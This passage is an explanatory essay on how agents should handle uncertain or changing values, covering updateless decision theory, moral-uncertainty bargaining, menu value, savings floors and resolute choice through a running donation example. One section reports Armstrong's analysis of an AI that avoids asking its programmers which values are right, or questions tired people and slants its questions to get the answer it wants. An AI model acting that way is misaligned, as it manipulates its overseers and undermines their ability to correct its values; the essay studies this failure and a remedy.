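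Letting the earlier agent choose a rule for learning values along with a policy doesn't work either. The rule would take what the later agent knows and return a utility function on a common scale, and the earlier agent would pick the rule and policy that scored best together. This fails presumably because the easiest way to get a high score would be to adopt a rule under which the agent values whatever is plentiful.

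The remaining option is to go back to earlier preferences as well as earlier beliefs. These would include preferences about how one's values should change, and the earlier agent would use them to choose both the policy and the rule for learning values. It may be no odder for an earlier self to tell a later one what to want than to tell her what to do, since everybody's values come from somewhere. The result is closer to an ethical theory than to a theory of decisions.

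A traditional follower of UDT would find this less surprising, because early versions of the theory assumed that preferences never change. Going back was a way of preserving them, and any later change in the utility function counted as a fault. That suits an agent whose preferences are settled from the start, but people's are not. Ana has preferences about how her values should change, since she welcomes learning and rejects drift, but she acquired those preferences too. At eleven, Mark had firm views about how his values should change, and few people would want an eleven-year-old to set policy for the adult.

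A simpler proposal is to treat what one values as an unknown quantity to maximise. Dogs and apples would be worth having only because they might supply it, and plain UDT could handle the rest. But nobody can observe this quantity directly, so the agent still needs a rule for drawing conclusions about it from experience. That rule could be very flexible, such as "let a copy of me think about ethics for a year," though somebody still has to choose it at the start. That may suit Alan, but not the school-leaver, whose values will develop along with her understanding of the work.

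### Paperclips, lollipops and who gets a seat

Suppose there are two possible worlds. In one, lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, and in the other it is the reverse. You want as many paperclips as possible, but you are in the lollipop world. Someone who wants lollipops tells you that, before he knew which world he was in, he committed to giving all his resources to paperclip-makers in the paperclip world if they would give him all of theirs in the lollipop world. He now asks you to give him all your resources.

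UDT recommends paying for the same reason it recommends that Ana swap. One objection is that an agent who accepts such deals can lose everything to possibilities that never happened. Anyone who can describe a world in which your resources would have done a great deal for some easily satisfied value can demand payment from you.

Defenders answer that accepting some deals doesn't commit an agent to accepting all of them. It would be mad, for example, to give all your resources to someone who wanted to maximise pain just because pain was easy to produce in this world. Critics reply that an agent that simply maximises expected value will accept any deal that its beliefs make look good enough. It can refuse by assigning almost no probability to the worlds that would make the deal worthwhile, but then its refusal depends entirely on its choice of beliefs, and there is no privileged way to choose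 them.

Ana has a smaller version of this problem. If the bargain includes every value she might come to hold and divides the money in proportion to their probabilities, her 25% chance of drifting gives the kitchen $25,000. Dividing the other $75,000 between health and nature in the ratio 60 to 40 would give an expected score of about 46, far below the 75 she would expect with no plan. So before her possible selves can bargain, she has to exclude those she regards as corrupted, and the bargain doesn't help her identify them.

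### Bargaining among moral theories

Philosophers have worked out internal bargains in more detail for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. The leading alternative to bargaining is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means calculating expected value using scores from each moral theory. Ana's table already works this way. Under this rule, if she had to give the money away today, she would give it all to health, which scores 68, rather than nature, which scores 52.

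Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, describes an investment banker in almost exactly Ana's position, with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours future generations. Suppose that, on each theory, a dollar for its favoured cause is five times as good as a dollar for the other. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would then have the banker give everything to health. Lloyd finds it more plausible that she should divide the money 60 to 40. He gets this result by imagining each theory as a person who owns a share of her resources in proportion to her credence in it, and who may spend that share or trade it. Here no trade would benefit both owners, so each gives to its own cause.

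If Ana divided her money the same way today, she would score 68 if health is right and 52 if nature is, or 61.6 on average. That average is 6.4 points lower than if she backed health alone, but her lowest possible score would be 52 instead of 20.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use the Nash solution instead, giving more probable theories more bargaining power. They point out that the fallback is hard to identify, since moral theories don't really negotiate and nothing would happen if they failed to agree. It might be a lottery in which each theory has a chance of dictating the choice, or the worst available outcome for every theory. Either fallback permits a 60/40 split in simple cases like the banker's. But Lloyd shows that with the lottery, a risk-averse theory will accept less to avoid losing everything. Under one form of risk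 aversion, the health theory's share falls from 60% to about half, even though the credence in it hasn't changed.

Another oddity is that, with the lottery as the fallback, the Nash solution ranks giving 60% to health and tossing a weighted coin for the whole sum equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin.

Bargaining does protect people from theories they hardly believe, which is part of why Plant (2022) defends it in *Wheeling and dealing*. Suppose Ana gave a 1% chance to a religion on which saving souls was worth 10,000 points on her scale. That alone would add 100 points to the expected score of funding missionaries, more than funding health could score, so maximising expected choiceworthiness would give the missionaries all her money. If each theory is instead allotted a share of the money, the missionaries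 get $1,000.

Bargaining also avoids the need to compare scores across theories. This helps when the theories have no common scale, but when they have one, it means ignoring real differences in stakes. Ana's table has a common scale, which removes one of the main reasons to bargain. Someone like Dana, who can't convert welfare into rights, has more to gain from bargaining.

### How much to put on the table

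A bargain among the values you might hold can be better when it covers several decisions, so that one can be traded against another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is equally confident in two moral theories. According to the first, reducing extinction risk matters a great deal, and killing the one is slightly better than letting two die. According to the second, not killing matters a great deal, and helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk.

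If she treats the two decisions separately, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each, and each theory scores 0 on average. If she treats them together, the solution is to let the two die and give the money to prevent extinction. She then follows each theory on the decision where its stakes are higher, so each scores 9 out of a possible 10.

In principle, then, the best bargain would cover every decision of a lifetime. Nobody could work it out, and a bargain over only some decisions may recommend something quite different. Maximising expected choiceworthiness doesn't have this problem when the decisions are morally separate, because you can add each theory's score for one decision to its score for the next. *Wheeling and dealing* treats the problem as a sign that planning a life is complicated, even for somebody certain of her morality. That seems a fair defence of the theory, but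 it doesn't tell Jenny which decisions to include.

In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. By the time they published their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they thought it was an open question which approach was better.

### Who enforces the agreement?

A bargain over several decisions takes time to carry out, and the side that benefits first may have no reason to keep its promise. Lloyd gives an example that applies to two charitable gifts. Suppose a donor has 100 units of money to spend now on vaccines or scholarships, and another 100 to spend later on scholarships or woodland. She is equally confident in two theories. The first values a unit spent on vaccines at 10, on scholarships at 2 and on woodland at 1. The second swaps the values for vaccines and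 woodland.

If each theory controls half of each gift, both get 750 points. If they agree to spend the whole first gift on vaccines and the whole second gift on woodland, both get 1,100. But once she has bought the vaccines, the first theory would do better if she spent its half of the second gift on scholarships.

*Wheeling and dealing* offers an answer based on repeated bargaining between the moral views a person finds plausible. Suppose someone is 60% confident that eating factory-farmed meat is fine and 40% confident that it is seriously wrong. She could always order the meat, since the more probable view is stronger. But if each view is entitled to a share of her future time and money, the stronger view has a reason to give way over dinner and ask for something later, perhaps more charity work. If it always overrode the other view, it could expect no cooperation when it needed some.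 Similarly, two people playing a game may each gain by cheating once, but both do better by cooperating if they expect to keep playing.

The threat of retaliation works for people, who can refuse to cooperate. A moral theory can't retaliate, so the threat is real only if the person herself carries it out on the theory's behalf. The threat is weaker still for Ana, who has only one gift to make. Once she learns that health is right, there will be no nature-loving Ana left to retaliate.

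Lloyd's view doesn't rely on enforcement. He thinks the donor should ask at each point what her theories would have agreed to if she had always had her present credences and evidence. If she is still evenly divided when the second gift comes, the answer is the same as before, and she should buy woodland even if she failed to buy the vaccines. But if she has largely given up one of the theories, that theory loses most of its claim. Lloyd thinks it wrong for her to be governed by the "dead hand" of her past beliefs.

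Lloyd applies this even to bargains that work like insurance. In another of his examples, there is a 20% chance that the agent will receive a second sum of money, and one theory gives up something now for more control of that sum if it arrives. Under the original contract, about 75 of the 100 units would then go where this theory recommends. He thinks the agent should instead act as if she had always known the money was coming, which would reduce the figure to about 55, even though the theory has already given something up for the larger share.

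So the property-rights view and the updateless view disagree about Ana's swap, although both involve bargains. On Lloyd's view, if Ana is certain that health is right, she should act as if she had always been certain. Nature then owns none of the money, and she gives it all to health. On the updateless view, the agreement matters because she made it, or would have made it, before she knew that health was right.

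If Ana wants the swap to happen, she will have to use the devices already described. She could adopt a priority rule, or tell Omar to pay nature if she names health and health if she names nature. Omar might reasonably doubt that she had thought this through, because he would be overruling her when she had not drifted and was right about what she valued.

### Possibilities you hadn't thought of

An agreement made in advance covers only the possibilities someone thought of. In year four, Ana might first hear of charities that prevent wars and realise that she would have given them a share of the probability from the start. Open-minded updatelessness lets her revise a commitment in such cases. When she conceives of a new possibility, she asks what probability she should have given it at the outset and follows the plan that would have been best given that probability.

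This is different from acting on the latest evidence. Suppose Alice is driving towards another car and each driver can swerve or keep going. The other driver moves first and can predict exactly what Alice will do. If she is the sort of person who keeps going whatever happens, he will predict this and swerve, so she commits to keeping going. Then he keeps going too, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are crazy and never swerve.

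Suppose Alice loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she swerves, and nothing if the other driver swerves. Let $p$ be the probability she should have given at the start to the other driver being crazy. If her policy is to always keep going, she loses $10p$ on average, because only crazy drivers hit her. If her policy is to swerve when the other driver doesn't, she loses 1, because every driver then keeps going. So she should swerve if $p$ is above 10%. If $p$ is 20%, for example, she loses 2 on average by sticking to her commitment and 1 by revising it.

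But a sane driver who can predict that Alice is open-minded will keep going on purpose, so that she thinks of crazy drivers and swerves. He exploits her in the sense that she loses 1 to him when a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. She could decide to revise her plans only when nobody could exploit the revision, but then she would have to keep going here and would lose 2 on average. In some situations, no policy is both the best by her improved starting beliefs and safe from exploitation. Exploitation seems worth accepting here, since an Alice who had known about crazy drivers from the start would also have chosen to swerve.

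It is less clear that open-mindedness solves the wider problem of commitment races. When agents can predict one another, each may gain by committing first and leaving the others to adapt. This tempts each to commit before thinking very hard, so the least informed commitments may be the ones that stick. Open-mindedness helps because an agent can commit early and still revise its plan when it thinks of something new. But a rival might adopt an outrageous threat just so that the others will take it into account and give in. A defender of open-mindedness can reply that the rival is only telling the others something they would have wanted to know. This is persuasive if some agents really are disposed to make such threats, but less so if the rival became that way only to make the others give in.

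As a compromise, an agent can choose its policy as if it knew slightly less than it does, and apply that policy only to the near future. The policy is then more likely to fit the situation, but the agent loses some of the advantage of having committed earlier.

The closest thing Ana has to a rival is a fundraiser. If she gives a share of her money to every cause she wishes she had thought of, fundraisers have a reason to invent causes. She should assign each cause only the probability it would have deserved before the sales pitch, but after a good pitch it is hard to remember how little she would have cared before. However, nobody is trying to commit before she does, so she doesn't need to settle the terms today.

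## The case for keeping options open

If Ana doesn't need to settle anything today, she could leave the money in her account and decide in ten years, when she will know which cause is right instead of having to guess. If her values had no chance of drifting, waiting would score 100, promising the money to health would score 68, and no plan, rule, delegate or bargain could improve on waiting.

Waiting also keeps the other devices available. If Ana leaves the money alone this year, she can still put it in a trust next year, but if she signs an irrevocable deed this year, she can't take the money back. So someone who can't decide whether to bind herself seems to have a reason to put off that decision too. The case for waiting doesn't depend on the moral claim that the later Ana has more right to decide.

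### Kreps and the value of a menu

The economist David Kreps made this idea precise in 1979 by asking which sets of options a person would like to choose from later. Someone booking a restaurant for next Friday may prefer one that serves fish and curry to one that serves only fish, even if she likes fish better today, because she doesn't know what she will fancy on Friday. As Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, point out, Kreps showed that uncertainty about future tastes can always represent a preference of this kind. The person values a menu $M$ at

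$$V(M)=\sum_s p_s \max_{x \in M} u_s(x),$$

where $p_s$ is the probability that she will turn out to have taste $s$, and $u_s(x)$ is how good option $x$ is by that taste. She finds the best item on the menu for each taste she might have, then averages.

A menu with only health is worth 68 to Ana, and a menu with only nature is worth 52. A menu with both is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 = 100. Adding nature to the health-only menu raises its value by 32 points, although she will fund only one of them. Adding the kitchen does not change the value, because she would not choose it whichever cause was right.

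By this formula, an extra option can never make a menu worse, because the person can ignore it. The formula therefore can't explain why Schelling asked for a hotel room without a television, since he must have thought that having one would make his evening worse. It fails here because it uses the same tastes to choose an option and to score it. If Ana drifts, she will choose the kitchen, which will be best by her tastes at the time but score 0 by the values she would hold on reflection. Removing the kitchen therefore raises the worth of her menu from 75 to 90, the worth of her plan to choose between health and nature.

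### Looking more closely at the options

In 1967, I. J. Good published a result about ordinary information. Under fairly broad conditions, free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected score, because she can ignore it if it doesn't help. Economists have treated uncertainty about one's own values in the same way, as ignorance of a quantity that experience gradually reveals. Ana's case fits this well because her options stay the same for ten years while she learns which is better. The information is worth 100 − 68 = 32 points to her.

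London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a similar theorem for a different kind of learning, which they call value refinement, where an agent notices that one of her options is really several. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and can either divide it or fight over it. When they think harder about dividing it, they discover that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so each can have the part they care about most.

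In the simplest version of the theorem, one agent takes the option she currently rates highest, $A$, and divides it into two more specific options. She doesn't yet know how she will rate them. Call her later ratings $u_1$ and $u_2$, and let $w$ be the probability that doing $A$ would have meant doing the first. London and Mohseni make two main assumptions:

- Her present rating of $A$ equals the average rating she expects to give it after thinking, so $U_0(A) = \mathbb{E}[w u_1 + (1-w) u_2]$. They call this the refinement reflection principle.
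- There is some chance that $u_1$ and $u_2$ will differ.

She therefore expects her best option after refinement to be strictly better than her best option now. Before refinement she has to accept a weighted average of two numbers, but afterward she can take the larger one. The larger number is never below the average, and it is above the average whenever the two numbers differ and both have some weight.

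Suppose Ana divides "health" into hospital equipment and nurse training. She expects one to be worth 78 and the other 58, but she has no idea which. If she gave to health without thinking, she would be equally likely to fund either, so her present score for health is the average, 68. After thinking about it, she can choose the one worth 78 and gain 10 points.

Ordinary information is worth nothing when no possible news would change the choice, but under London and Mohseni's assumptions, refinement always has a positive expected value. They also find that refinement helps in some conflicts where extra information can do harm because an opponent reacts to it. This requires some chance that the more specific options are not purely opposed, as with the seeds and the rind.

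The theorem is a good reason to think before acting, but a weaker reason to stay free for ten years, because Ana could think this month and bind herself next month. Refinement may even make binding more attractive. Suppose she divides up "nature" and finds a wetland restoration project that scores 80 whichever cause is right, because the wetland also filters a town's drinking water. Promising the money to this project today would score 80 with or without drift, compared with 75 if she stays free.

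London and Mohseni prove something similar for people like Dana, who has no common scale for welfare and rights. If she can't rule out finding an act that serves both values better, there is a positive probability that refinement will reveal one, and then she won't need to weigh them against each other. But the probability could be tiny, and she may still face the same dilemma after thinking it through.

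The main theorem assumes that thinking takes no time or effort. A second theorem subtracts a fixed penalty for each refinement and assumes that each one adds a smaller gain than the last. The agent should then keep refining until the next refinement's expected gain is smaller than the penalty. If Ana expected four refinements to gain her 10, 6, 3 and 1 points, and each carried a penalty of 4 points for effort or delay, she would stop after two with a net gain of 8. A penalty that rises unpredictably, such as the risk that a good project closes while she is thinking about it, would need a different model.

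Drift is a more serious omission. London and Mohseni deliberately set aside transformations of preference and study an agent who becomes clearer about commitments she already endorses. Their reflection principle suits that kind of change but would give a strange result for Ana's drift. She rates the kitchen at 0 today. If she has a 25% chance of drifting and would then rate it at 100, her expected later rating is 25. The principle would require her to rate it at 25 today, but she has no reason to defer to a rating she would give only because her values had been corrupted.

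### How much drift waiting can survive

Leaving Ana free beats binding her to health unless $q$, her chance of drifting, is above 32%. That threshold is fairly high, but it assumes Ana is certain to learn which cause is right.

Many people reach sixty without having worked out what they care about. Suppose an undrifted Ana has a probability $k$ of learning which cause is right in the ten years, and otherwise follows her best guess, which is health. Leaving her free then scores

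$$(1-q)(68+32k).$$

If Ana has only an even chance of learning, she averages 84 if she doesn't drift. With a 25% chance of drift, keeping her options open averages 0.75 × 84 = 63, and she would do better to promise the money to health today.

| Chance that an undrifted Ana learns which cause is right | 10% chance of drift | 25% chance of drift | 40% chance of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 75 | 60 |
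| 50% | 75.6 | 63 | 50.4 |
| 0% | 61.2 | 51 | 40.8 |

Keeping Ana's options open is better than binding her to health whenever it scores above 68. If she has a 25% chance of drifting, she needs about a 71% chance of learning the answer for waiting to be worthwhile. The value of keeping her options open therefore depends as much on how fast she learns as on how likely she is to drift.

The same comparison can help her decide when to bind herself. Suppose the risk of drift builds up evenly, at about 2.8% a year, and each year adds ten percentage points to her chance of having learned the answer. If she waits one year and then binds herself to whichever cause looks best, she gains 3.2 points from the extra knowledge and loses about 2 to the risk of drift. She should wait, and in this example the same is true every year until the tenth. If she learned half as fast, she would gain only 1.6 points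 in the first year, and she should bind herself at once.

Once Ana has learned the answer, staying free only exposes her to drift. If she were sure to know the right cause by year five, she could bind herself to it then and score about 87, compared with 75 if she waited ten years. A sensible defender of flexibility would therefore advise her to keep her options open only until she has learned what she can, which may be well before the money is due.

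A better argument for complete freedom is that Ana may be wrong about what counts as drift, as Verbeek's Mark was at eleven. Perhaps in some of the cases where she expects to want the kitchen, she would have learned that she had been neglecting herself. Suppose that in those cases the kitchen scores 100 and both charities score 0. If half of her 25% chance of drift were really learning, leaving her free would score 87.5, while the plan to give to health or nature would score 82.5 even if she followed it perfectly. Complete freedom is the better choice if more than 37.5% of what she calls drift is really learning. She can't easily estimate that percentage, because she would have to judge values she doesn't yet hold.

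### A floor on savings

It is possible to bind oneself against one kind of change while staying free to respond to another. Amador and colleagues studied this with a saver who will learn something about her own tastes but will also be tempted to spend too much. She divides a fixed sum between spending now, $c$, and saving for later, $k$. Before the first period begins, she values each division at

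$$\theta U(c) + W(k),$$

where $\theta$ measures how much she will value spending in the first period. It might be high if she fell in love with sailing, or low if she found she preferred staying at home. She learns $\theta$ only when the period begins, and by then she values the division at

$$\theta U(c) + \beta W(k),$$

with $\beta$ below 1, so she gives too little weight to the future. Her earlier and later selves agree about $\theta$ and disagree about $\beta$. This is close to the distinction between learning and drift, since she would welcome acting on her new taste but would reject the extra impatience.

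If she already knew $\theta$, she could fix her spending and remove every other option. If $\beta$ were 1, she should leave herself completely free. If other people could verify her tastes, she could write a contract that allowed more spending whenever $\theta$ was high. The problem arises because only she can observe $\theta$, and she will exaggerate it once she is tempted.

Suppose she has $100, $U$ and $W$ are both logarithms, $\beta$ is 0.8, and $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The best rule is then to save at least $44 and stay free to choose what to do with the rest.

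| Taste for spending now ($\theta$) | Spending she would want in advance | Spending if she is free | Spending under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $33 | $38 | $38 |
| 1.0 | $50 | $56 | $56 |
| 1.5 | $60 | $65 | $56 |

The rule lets her spend slightly too much when her taste for spending is ordinary and makes her spend slightly too little when it is strong. It constrains her only when $\theta$ is above 1. In those cases $\theta$ averages 1.25, and she would have wanted in advance to spend about $56 if her taste were that strong.

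Nothing she could learn about her tastes would justify spending more than $60. If she wants to spend $65, that is partly impatience, so she can safely remove the option. The best limit is somewhat lower than $60, because just below that point the rule still prevents more overspending than useful spending. A stronger bias raises the minimum she should have to save. If $\beta$ were 0.6, that minimum would be $48, and the rule would constrain her about 86% of the time instead of half the time.

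A simple floor is not always best. Amador and colleagues prove that it is best exactly when strong tastes do not become rare too quickly. If $f(\theta)$ is the probability density of her tastes and is smooth, the condition is

$$\theta \frac{f'(\theta)}{f(\theta)} \ge -\frac{2-\beta}{1-\beta}$$

for every taste too weak for the floor to constrain. With $\beta = 0.8$ the right-hand side is −6, so a 1% increase in $\theta$ must not reduce its density by more than about 6%. The example passes easily because every taste in the range is equally likely. The condition covers most distributions when the bias is mild.

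When the condition fails, she can do better by also banning a range in the middle, such as spending between $40 and $45. If she would have spent an amount in that range, she now has to spend either $40 or $45. Moving down helps her, because she was going to overspend, and moving up hurts her. If density falls steeply as taste gets stronger, most of the affected cases lie near the bottom of the range, so she would usually move down.

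Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the original paper's other results. They showed that the best arrangement can involve burning money, which means deliberately making some choices wasteful, for example with a withdrawal penalty that nobody receives. This can be best even for the person with the strongest need to spend, although the original paper had concluded that a floor would always suit that person.

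Ana's plan to give the money to health or nature works like the savings floor, because it rules out only the kitchen. It also works when she learns slowly. If Ana has only an even chance of discovering the right cause when she hasn't drifted, the plan scores 0.75 × 84 + 0.25 × 60 = 78, compared with 68 for binding her to health and 63 for leaving her free.

But the saver, unlike Ana, knows which way temptation will push her. Ana can guarantee the kitchen a minimum level of support because she expects changes in her values to make her selfish. If they might instead make her fanatical about one of the two causes, she would not know which options to remove.

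### Choosing what to learn

While Ana waits, she decides what to read, whom to talk to and where to volunteer, and these choices may affect which cause she ends up valuing. If she already hopes for a particular answer, she may look for it without quite admitting that she is.

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) works out when an agent has a reason to do this. His example is a machine evenly split between the view that it should bake cakes and the view that it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and before acting it can ask its programmers which view is correct. Each cake or death counts for 1 on the view that favours it.

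If the machine doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because they score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by its mixed values and a cake scores only 0.5. Suppose it does ask. Half the time it will learn that cake is right and bake one, and half the time it will learn that death is right and cause three. A badly designed machine would go on scoring these results by its present mixed values, and get

$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 1.$$

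The agent would therefore refuse to ask. Its mistake is to judge what it will do after learning by its current values, which it will have corrected by then. If it instead scores each result by the view it will then know is right, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it asks.

A better-designed machine can still have a reason to avoid the question. Suppose it has worked out that the programmers will answer "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1, whereas if it doesn't, its values officially stay at fifty-fifty and it scores 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have given something up to get the same answer. Armstrong suggests that such an agent might question people who are tired, or word its questions to get the reply it wants.

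Armstrong's remedy, which he calls conservation of expected ethics, applies a rule about ordinary evidence to values. Under that rule, a rational person can't expect an investigation to make her more confident of something on average, because if she did, she should already be more confident. Similarly, nothing the agent can do should change the average probability it expects to give to any value being correct. If the agent knows that the programmers will say "cake", it should favour cake before it asks.

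That condition is slightly too weak. Suppose the machine doesn't know which option is easy, but knows the programmers will tell it that the right one is the hard one. Cake and death are still equally likely to be right, so the condition holds. Yet the machine would score 1 if it asked and 1.5 if it didn't, so it would again avoid asking. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact about the world, including which option is easy.

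London and Mohseni's reflection principle, a similar condition, requires an agent's present ratings to match the ratings she expects to have. Armstrong's machines show how an agent can go wrong when such a condition fails. So the argument for waiting needs to assume that Ana learns honestly. If she chose her reading so that she ended up valuing health whichever cause was right, ten years of study would teach her nothing. Leaving her free would then score 0.75 × 68 = 51, 17 points less than promising the money to health today.

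She can reduce the risk by choosing her sources before she has a favourite, or by letting somebody else choose them. But waiting still won't be neutral for everyone. Alan can taste the beans without changing whether he likes them. The school-leaver who spends a year on a hospital ward while she keeps her options open may come to love nursing because of that year, when a year in a law office might have made her love law instead. She had no earlier preference to discover, so she can't satisfy Armstrong's condition just by being honest. Since where she waits may decide which career she comes to love, she might do better to choose the place deliberately.

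### What people will pay for

Experimenters have studied whether people prefer to bind themselves or stay flexible, mostly to explain why people change their minds. Someone who plans to save and then spends may have given in to temptation or learned that she needed the money. She should be willing to pay to remove options if she foresees temptation, and to keep them if she expects to learn something.

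*Pre-commitment and Flexibility in a Time Decision Experiment* (Casari, 2009) found widespread commitment, which suggested that people's preferences were changing and that uncertainty was not the main reason they reversed their choices. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about personal data. Cofone offered 357 people a $7 coffee voucher if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if they kept these private. They could choose immediately, or a week later when they would know more about the website.

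In one group, waiting reduced both vouchers by $1, and 14.4% waited. In another, choosing immediately reduced them by $1, and 10% paid that to choose the private voucher immediately. Cofone takes this as a sign that people wanted flexibility more than commitment. But these were only 17 and 12 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Another 29% of the second group paid the dollar to choose the voucher with disclosure immediately. Cofone doesn't count them as binding themselves against temptation, and some may just have wanted to get the decision over with.

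Cofone puts more weight on the finding that 61% waited when choosing immediately cost a dollar, compared with 22% when neither choice cost anything. This large difference has a simpler explanation than a desire for flexibility. With a dollar at stake, someone who cared only about getting the biggest voucher would also have waited, because waiting paid a dollar more.

Coutts and Toussaert (2025), in *Beliefs about Choice Reversals*, designed an experiment in which people report directly how uncertain they are about their own future choices. Participants say how many screens of a dull slider-dragging task, from 10 to 100, they would like to do in a week's time, and how likely they think they are to choose each amount when the day comes. They can then add options to an empty menu, with the first free and each further one costing a penny, and remove options from a full menu for a penny each.

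In a pilot with 58 people, 41% changed their choice a week later. When asked for a single prediction, 86% said they would stick to their original choice, but only 24% were certain of their later choice when they could spread their predictions over several amounts. Of the participants, 45% paid to add options and 36% paid to remove them. Only 12% of those who added options had been certain of their later choice, compared with 34% of those who did not. Among those who removed options, 24% had been certain, the same as among everyone else.

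This fits the idea that people who are unsure want flexibility, but the pilot is small and its evidence is mixed. The people who paid for more options did not, on average, think more amounts were possible. The full study should have 1,000 participants, but Coutts and Toussaert had posted no results when they last updated its registration in September 2025. Some of the apparent demand for commitment may also come from people choosing it by mistake. Suchy and Toussaert (2024) cite recent evidence of this in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?* and propose to test it with meal orders.

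None of these participants had to work out what mattered most to them, so the experiments are only a rough guide to what someone like Ana would want. Still, about 16% of the people in the pilot paid both to add options to one menu and to remove them from the other. They might have been confused, or they might have expected to learn something during the week and also known which choices they wanted to keep out of reach.

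## Is it rational to follow the plan when it now looks wrong?

Suppose Ana's values have drifted by year ten. The plan in her notebook is to give the money to health or nature, whichever she judges right. But she now wants to spend it on the kitchen, the money is in her account, and nobody will stop her. If the plan matched what she now thinks best, she wouldn't need it. Since it doesn't, following it means doing something she thinks is worse, which looks irrational. So a plan seems to be either unnecessary or irrational to follow.

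Verbeek finds the same problem in his story of Ulysses and the bar. If Ulysses will still prefer dinner when his friends call out, he can walk past without having decided to in advance. If he will be too weak to resist, a decision alone is unlikely to keep him out. The hard case is when he is still thinking clearly but comes to prefer the bar, because under the standard theory of choice he should then go in.

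### The toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published a pure version of the problem in 1983. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. He can reliably detect intentions. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, which will reach your bank before you are due to drink. You may not hire a hypnotist, or make a bet that would give you a new reason to drink.

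Say you would pay $10,000 to avoid a day's illness. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking will leave you $10,000 worse off in both cases, so you will have no reason to drink. Since you can see this tonight, you can't sincerely intend to drink, and you get nothing. Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention just because they would benefit from having it. They also need a reason to do what they intend.

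Yet someone who could form the intention and carry it out would be $990,000 better off. Verbeek distinguishes two views of what makes a plan rational. One is that it is rational to plan an act only if the act would be rational anyway. The other, which he holds, is that the reasons for a plan can include benefits that no longer apply when the time comes to act, such as avoiding a last-minute mistake. The million dollars is an extreme example of such a benefit.

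The puzzle differs from Ana's problem in two ways. The billionaire pays for the intention alone, but Ana's plan does no good unless she carries it out. Also, in the puzzle you want the same things at midnight as you do the next afternoon, while Ana, if her values have drifted, no longer wants what she wanted when she made the plan.

### How three kinds of chooser would handle Ana's plan

A naive chooser adopts whatever plan looks best today and assumes she will follow it. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and plans around it, removing options if necessary. A resolute chooser carries out her earlier plan because she adopted it, even if she wouldn't choose it now.

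Suppose a lawyer offers to put Ana's $100,000 in a trust. She couldn't withdraw the money, and the trust would pay it to whichever of the two causes she names in year ten. He charges $4,000, which she would pay from her ordinary savings.

| Ana's way of choosing | What she does today | What she does if she drifts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Writes the plan in her notebook | Buys the kitchen | 75 |
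| Sophisticated, with the trust on offer | Pays the lawyer | Names a cause at random | 90, but she has $4,000 less in savings |
| Sophisticated, with no trust on offer | Leaves herself free, because giving to health today would score only 68 | Buys the kitchen, as she predicted | 75 |
| Resolute | Writes the plan in her notebook | Gives to the cause she knows is right | 100 |

If Ana is resolute, she does better than she would even with a trust. Once her values have drifted, a trust can make her name a cause, though not necessarily the right one. If she is fully resolute, she still knows which cause is right, and she also keeps to the part of the plan that nobody can check.

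These scores measure what Ana would value on reflection, so they give the earlier Ana an excellent reason to hope that she will be resolute, but they don't give the drifted Ana a reason to be resolute.

### McClennen and Gauthier

Edward McClennen, who developed the idea of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), tried to supply that reason. Adrian Piper explains in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that McClennen wanted a plan the agent could defend both when she made it and when she acted on it. He argued on practical grounds that a person who can coordinate her choices over time saves resources she values at both times.

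In Ana's case, the resource is the lawyer's $4,000 fee. If she expects to abandon her plan, she will pay him, and a drifted Ana will have no kitchen and less money to spend on herself. If she can rely on her later self, she will keep the $4,000, and a drifted Ana can at least buy a good oven. Both the earlier and the later Ana prefer the second arrangement.

This argument works only if Ana would otherwise have bound herself. If no lawyer offered a trust, a sophisticated Ana would leave herself free, and the drifted Ana would get her kitchen. Being resolute would then make the drifted Ana worse off by her own standards, so McClennen's argument gives her no reason to be resolute. Even with the trust on offer, she can point out in year ten that the $4,000 is already in her account and she will keep it if she buys the kitchen. She is then in the same position as someone who already has the million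 and is deciding whether to drink the toxin. To answer her, McClennen has to persuade her to judge the whole plan instead of the one act that remains.

Piper argues that resolute choice can be justified even when neither the earlier nor the later self gains from it. It would then be something like a law of rationality in Kant's sense, and it would cover even resolutions a person never made but would have made if she had thought about the matter earlier. McClennen resisted separating the idea from its practical basis.

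Bratman also objects to McClennen's idea of a fair bargain between a person's earlier and later selves. In a real bargain, each side can respond if the other cheats. The Ana who wrote the notebook will not be around in year ten to respond if her later self cheats.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), David Gauthier's test for whether to follow a plan is whether adopting it and carrying it out leaves you better off than never adopting it. Drinking the toxin passes, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Returning a favour also passes. If your neighbour helps with your harvest this week because you promised to help with his next week, keeping your word leaves you worse off than cheating but better off than having made no deal.

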